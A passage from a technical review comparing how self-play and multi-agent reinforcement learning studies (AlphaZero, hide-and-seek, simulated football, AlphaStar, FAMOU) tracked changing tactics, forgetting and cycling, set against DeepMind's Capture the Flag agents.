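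This stops a version that has got worse from producing the next batch of games, but it would not stop a cycle, because each version in a cycle beats the previous one. The evidence against a cycle is therefore the smooth rating curve and the large wins over earlier programs, and both have the same limits as the FTW ratings.

AlphaGo Zero had two other advantages over the FTW agents. It learned from positions in its most recent 500,000 games, about a tenth of the run, so each update included play by somewhat older versions. It also searched ahead before every move, simulating 1,600 continuations, so it could work out a reply to a sequence it had not met for a long time, while an FTW agent has to rely on what its network has retained.

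DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, played chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) plotted how often it played the 12 most popular human chess openings during training. AlphaZero found all 12 by itself and played each frequently at some point.

The researchers then had the finished program play from each of these openings, whether or not it would still have chosen them. It played 100 games per opening against Stockfish, a leading chess program, half as White and half as Black.

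| Starting position | Games | AlphaZero won | Drawn | AlphaZero lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| The 12 openings | 1,200 | 290 | 886 | 24 |

AlphaZero did slightly worse from the set openings than from the normal starting position, but it lost only 2% of the games. Its worst result was with Black in one form of the Sicilian Defence, where it won three games, drew 40 and lost seven. So even if it had stopped choosing some of these openings, it could still play them well. The search may have made up for gaps in what the network retained, so the result applies to the whole program, not the network alone.

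AlphaZero also dropped AlphaGo Zero's 55% test and always produced training games with its latest network. It still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero in 60 of 100 games of Go. The test was evidently not an essential safeguard, at least in a game where the program can search ahead.

### Successive counters in hide-and-seek

The reasons for changes in tactics are much clearer in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) than they often are in board games, because each new tactic counters the one before. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. At each moment, the hiders gained a point if no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise. The seekers' rewards were the reverse. The seekers could not move for the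 first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

| Games played | New tactic |
|---|---|
| Start of training | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock the boxes in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers push ramps against the shelters and jump in |
| About 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them |
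| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

To track these tactics, Baker and colleagues measured how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked, both during the preparation time and over the whole game. The agents played against the current versions of their opponents, so the measurements reflect changes on both sides. All three training runs went through the same six stages.

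In hide-and-seek, the order of tactics still depended on the game world. When the researchers removed the walls, the agents reached only two to four stages, depending on what else varied between games. In some of these versions, the hiders ran away and used boxes as moving shields. If the same is true of Capture the Flag, the FTW agents might have developed a different sequence on DeepMind's outdoor maps, even if the indoor sequence is repeatable.

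The hiders kept building shelters and added precautions, and the seekers went back to using ramps, but in a new way. A count of ramp use alone could have made this new tactic look like the return of an old one. Home base defence in Capture the Flag may also have returned in a new form.

Preparing against every threat takes time, and working together helped. Teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. The number locked rose far less than in proportion to team size, although there were at most nine boxes to lock. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock all the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time.

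Baker and colleagues tested a saved policy from each of the six stages on five new tasks, but did not report matches between old and new agents. In one task, the agent had to find a box, lock it and return to where it had started. Performance on this task improved with every stage, and the final policy did 20% better than the first.

In another task, the agent stayed in one place and watched six boxes move left or right until they disappeared behind walls. The researchers froze the policy and trained a small classifier to predict from the policy's memory how many boxes had gone each way. The policy from the first stage, when agents only ran and chased, did extremely well, but later policies had lost this ability.

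This is direct evidence that a system can lose an ability while its tactics become more sophisticated. But the evidence concerns information in the network's memory rather than a tactic that could win or lose games, and counting hidden boxes may have stopped being useful. DeepMind trained similar classifiers on the FTW agents' networks, and the same approach could show whether agents late in training still keep track of a teammate they no longer follow.

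### From chasing the ball to sharing the pitch

DeepMind's simulated football is closer to Capture the Flag, because it also used two-player teams, population-based training and evolving reward weights. Liu and colleagues recorded how fast each agent moved towards the ball and how often teammates were at least five metres apart. Early in training, both players rushed to the ball and crowded each other, but later they chased it less and spread out.

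The total number of passes stayed about the same, but passes of more than 10 metres became much more common, until they were as frequent as interceptions over the same distance. A Capture the Flag cluster could likewise stay constant while the behaviour within it changed.

They also put two snapshots of one agent in the same situation. The agent had the ball, two opponents stood in front of it, and a teammate waited on the left or the right. The early snapshot, from 5 billion steps, completed no passes in 100 short episodes with the teammate on one side and 31 with the teammate on the other. The late snapshot, from 80 billion steps, completed 76 and 56. Both snapshots started from the same positions, so the increase can't come from the late agent getting into better passing positions during the match.

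*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) describes a harder version in which the players had humanoid bodies and first had to learn to run and get up after a fall. DeepMind's researchers trained three separate populations of 16 agents and tracked their progress using 13 other agents of varied skill and style, which took no part in training.

*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* measured division of labour as the share of time when exactly one player on a team was within two metres of the ball. This share fell during roughly the first 24 hours of training and later rose above 85%. The measure depends on where both teammates are at the same moment, so it can detect coordination that the FTW agents' individual averages miss.

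Throughout training, the researchers also tested how often a player with the ball kicked it towards the side where its teammate was waiting. The score fell below 50% early on, meaning the player more often kicked the ball away from its teammate, and then rose to 60%. By the end of training, 6% of touches were passes.

Another method measured how much a player paid attention to others. The researchers moved one object to a random place, left everything else unchanged, and calculated how much the player's choice of action changed. After about five hours of training, moving the ball had 40 times as much effect as moving the teammate, but by the end of training it had less than five times as much. The same method could be applied to snapshots of the FTW agents to show whether agents late in training ignored their teammates or took account of them while going elsewhere.

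Both football projects make DeepMind's explanation for the decline of teammate following more plausible. Their players crowded together at first and learned to spread out as they improved, and in the humanoid version several independent measures of teamwork rose at the same time. But the football agents earned a reward for moving towards the ball, which gave them a direct reason to crowd it early on. The FTW agents earned no reward for being near a teammate, so they must have started following for another reason.

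In the football research, three teams also formed a cycle. To choose opponents for their evaluation, Liu and colleagues ran a million matches among ten teams trained by different methods. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. The average goal differences among the three didn't fit a single ranking either. Elo ratings put B first and A fifth, and predicted that B would beat A 62% of the time.

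The result shows that cycles can occur among trained teams in a game much like Capture the Flag, and that ratings do not always reveal them. It does not show that training itself cycled, because these teams were not snapshots from one training run.

### AlphaStar's stored opponents

DeepMind kept old opponents in training for AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, to prevent forgetting and cycling. In StarCraft II, players choose which units to build before they know exactly what the opponent has built, so many strategies do well against some opponents and badly against others.

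In the 2019 *Nature* paper on AlphaStar, Oriol Vinyals and colleagues described a "league" of players. The system periodically saved a frozen copy of each learning player and kept it as an opponent. The main players spent 35% of their training matches on self-play and 50% against stored players from the whole league. The remaining 15% were against old players that they could no longer beat and against exploiters, which were trained to find the main players' weaknesses.

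The system gave stored opponents that were hard to beat a higher chance of selection. One of its rules weights each opponent by

(1 − p)^k

where p is the learner's chance of beating that opponent and k controls how strongly the rule favours difficult ones. The table compares this rule, with k = 2, with the FTW system's preference for even matches. It assumes only four possible opponents.

| Learner's chance of winning | Share of matches under the FTW rule | Share under AlphaStar's rule |
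|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 14% | 4% |
| 50% | 70% | 27% |
| 20% | 14% | 69% |

Unlike the FTW rule, AlphaStar's rule favours stronger opponents over weaker ones, so the learner almost never plays easy opponents. If the learner forgets how to beat an old player, that player quickly takes up most of the matches until the learner can beat it again.

AlphaStar's league kept frozen copies of weak players with unusual tactics, whereas the FTW system could overwrite such players. The league's exploiters only had to expose a weakness that the main players could then learn to fix, so they did not need to play well against every opponent.

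Vinyals and colleagues tested several ways of choosing opponents in a smaller version of the system. They rated the resulting players and measured each one's lowest win rate against its own past versions. Plain self-play produced a high rating but more forgetting than methods that included old players. This is relevant to Capture the Flag because it shows that a highly rated agent can still be weak against earlier play.

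The full league trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. The researchers calculated which mixture of these players would be hardest to exploit. It consisted mostly of recent players, which suggests little forgetting or cycling. They also counted the units that players built during training and found that the exploiters switched between unit combinations much faster than the main players did.

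AlphaStar's main players had practised against its stored players, so their wins over them partly reflect that practice. Results against humans are a better test of whether the skills carried over, and AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. AlphaStar built on the FTW agents' population-based training but added the stored opponents. Training an FTW population with and without stored opponents would show whether they also help in Capture the Flag, and whether teammate following still disappears when they are used.

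### Fixed tests and recent self-play

Stored opponents are still used in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where drones learn to catch a target that is itself learning to escape. Each side plays half its training episodes against the other side's latest policy and half against frozen earlier ones, with more weight on the difficult ones. This is meant to stop either side from specialising against its current opponent and losing its ability to deal with earlier strategies.

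This kind of specialisation appeared in *PillagerBench* (2025), which tests teams of agents based on language models in the video game Minecraft. One such system, TactiCrafter, played 20 consecutive episodes against an identical copy of itself, and the researchers tested it against built-in opponents every five episodes. In one game, its average result improved from 8 points behind to 1.8 behind after 15 episodes. In another, where the opponent's strategy mattered much more, it fell from 3 points ahead to 5.2 behind after 20 episodes.

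The researchers repeated this only three times and played one test episode against each opponent, so the exact scores are uncertain. Practice against a copy helped when agents mainly needed to act efficiently, but did harm when success depended on responding to an unfamiliar strategy. This contrast is useful despite the uncertainty because Capture the Flag requires both skills.

In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) found a related problem with fixed opponents in a maritime version of capture the flag. Two teams of three simulated vessels compete on a field 160 metres long. The researchers had a language model rewrite programs of 500 to 1,700 lines, starting from four written by people, instead of training neural networks to play. Their system, FAMOU, tested each new program in matches and chose successful ones for further rewriting.

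If the opponents in these tests never change, programs can learn to beat those opponents without getting better in general. FAMOU therefore added each new champion to the pool of opponents and doubled the weight of whichever opponent the champion did worst against. With five equally weighted opponents, for example, that opponent's share of the score would rise from 20% to 40%, and the other four would drop to 15% each.

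Li and colleagues compared FAMOU with two systems that kept their opponents fixed. Those systems had largely stopped improving after 240 to 280 of the 400 rounds, while FAMOU kept improving. The difference was clearest against five new opponents that none of the systems had used for selection. FAMOU won 62% of matches against these opponents and 74% against familiar ones. With the same language model, ShinkaEvolve, the better of the two comparison systems, won 34% against the new opponents and 78% against familiar ones.

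The experiment is weaker evidence that the stored champions caused the difference. When the researchers removed only the stored champions, the overall score fell from 0.521 to 0.450, but they ran this test once. Scores of the full system with the same language model typically varied by about 0.11 between runs, which is more than the drop. FAMOU also repeated promising tests with 20 games per opponent instead of three, and removing those longer tests lowered the score further, to 0.385. Three-game results barely predicted a program's results over a longer series.

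The new programs had tactics that the original four lacked. One looked 1.5 seconds ahead along 23 possible headings, and another moved the defensive line back when teammates were out of action. The researchers listed these additions but did not count how often the vessels used them as the programs evolved, so the study can't show whether tactics appeared and faded as they did in DeepMind's game.

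DeepMind did not select FTW agents by their results against the scripted Bot 3 players, so selection did not favour specialising against those bots. But Bot 3 became too easy to beat for these matches to show much about the agents' later progress. Fixed opponents are useful if they play no part in selection, vary in style and remain hard to beat. The 13 evaluation agents in humanoid football were meant to meet these conditions.

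### Measurements that Capture the Flag lacks

Jaderberg and colleagues counted more kinds of behaviour than most of these studies did, and used a fixed opponent. They did not report counts from other training runs, tests of skills the agents had stopped using, or a table of results between snapshots. Ding's badminton study, described earlier, has the most complete table of that kind.

| System | What researchers counted over training | Opponents in the counts | Repeated runs | Test of older skills or snapshots | Results against older versions |
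|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag | Time spent on tactics | Scripted Bot 3 | Not reported | Not reported | Snapshots in rating matches, no table |
| AlphaGo Zero | Corner sequences | Itself | Not reported | Not reported | Ratings, and matches against the best version so far |
| AlphaZero | Chess openings | Itself | Not reported | Finished program played 12 set openings | Ratings |
| Hide-and-seek | Moving and locking objects | Current agents | Three | Policies from six stages on five tasks | Not reported |
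| Football, 2019 | Ball chasing, spacing, passes | Not specified | Not reported | Two snapshots on a passing task | Not reported |
| Humanoid football | Division of labour, passes | 13 agents kept out of training | Three | Passing task throughout training | Ratings against the 13 agents |
| AlphaStar | Units built | Players in the league | Not reported | Not reported | Lowest win rate against past versions |
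| Badminton | Not reported | Not applicable | Five for each way of choosing opponents | Snapshots in identical positions | Full table |
| Maritime capture the flag | New tactics listed, not counted | Not applicable | Three | Not reported | Past champions used in selection |
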